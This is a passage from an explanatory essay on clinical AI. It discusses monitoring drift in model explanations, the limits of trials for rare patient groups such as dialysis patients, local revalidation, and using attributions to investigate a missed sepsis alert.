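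This could happen because the laboratory has renamed its lactate test and the software now treats every result as missing. It could also happen because the ward has started admitting different patients, or because a new version of the model uses lactate less. To separate these causes, the hospital can run the software on a fixed set of old records as well as on current patients. If the explanations for the old records have changed, the cause is the model or the explanation method. Some explanation methods give slightly different results each time, so the hospital should repeat the calculation on the same data before choosing a threshold.

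Monitoring attributions for drift can miss changes in how inputs relate to outcomes, because an unchanged model's attributions depend on the inputs and not on what happens to the patients. If earlier treatment makes a lactate of 4 less dangerous than it used to be, the model will overestimate the risk while its explanations stay the same. Detecting this error requires comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

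Tracking explanations lets the hospital detect problems sooner because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But counting missing lactates each week would catch the renamed test just as quickly and with less effort. Explanation drift is most useful when many inputs have changed and the hospital needs to know which ones affect the model's predictions.

Britain may soon have better evidence on this. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of the national commission on AI in healthcare in October 2026. The MHRA also opened applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out AI devices under supervision. This phase will focus on monitoring after release.

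### Is validation enough?

Some critics think the effort put into explanations would be better spent on measuring results, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, who cite paracetamol, he points to drugs that doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how they worked, such as aspirin and lithium. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. In London's view, it can matter more that a system's results are accurate and verified than that anyone can explain how it produces them.

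At the MHRA's workshop, academics reported that some people will adopt an AI system on its performance alone, while others, especially those who want a human expert to stay involved, insist on explanations. The MHRA report, which isn't formal policy, also warns that many explanation methods add another layer on top of the black box instead of opening it.

London is right about the main claim in most safety cases. If the claim is that a sepsis alert saves lives, no attribution can support it as well as a good trial. But his standard is demanding. Drug companies usually have to show that patients do better, while many AI developers show only that a model predicted well on old records. The Copenhagen software detected cardiac arrests slightly earlier than dispatchers did, yet the trial found no significant benefit from showing dispatchers its alerts.

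Trials provide weaker evidence about rare cases. Suppose a trial of 3,000 patients includes 30 on dialysis, and the alert makes no dangerous errors for them. The true error rate in that group could still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, researchers would need about 300 dialysis patients with no such errors, or 30,000 patients in all if they recruited in the same way. An explanation might show much sooner that the model treats high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, as evidence of sepsis. Creatinine is nearly always high in people on dialysis, so the developers would know to test that group. They would still have to run that test, because explanations can be least reliable for unusual patients.

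A model can also pass validation in one hospital and fail in another, because its inputs depend partly on local habits, such as who orders a lactate test and when. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule could have failed this way. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, contains the same drug in every hospital. Each hospital should validate the model again, as London's supporters can argue, but it can't repeat a full trial every time it changes a protocol. If it knows which inputs the model depends on, it can tell which changes call for a new test. Similarly, doctors know how the liver breaks down warfarin, a blood thinner, so they can predict that certain antibiotics will make it more dangerous.

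Validation helps least after something has gone wrong. Suppose the 58-year-old man dies after the software treated his unmeasured lactate as normal and gave no alert. Investigators can't learn why the model missed his case from a trial showing that it catches most cases. The attribution can lead them to the lactate. They can then rerun the stored version of the model with the value from a later sample and see that it would have raised an alert. They can't be sure what his lactate was at the time of the prediction, but they have found a fault to add to the hazard log, and they can search for other patients whose missing result the software treated as normal.
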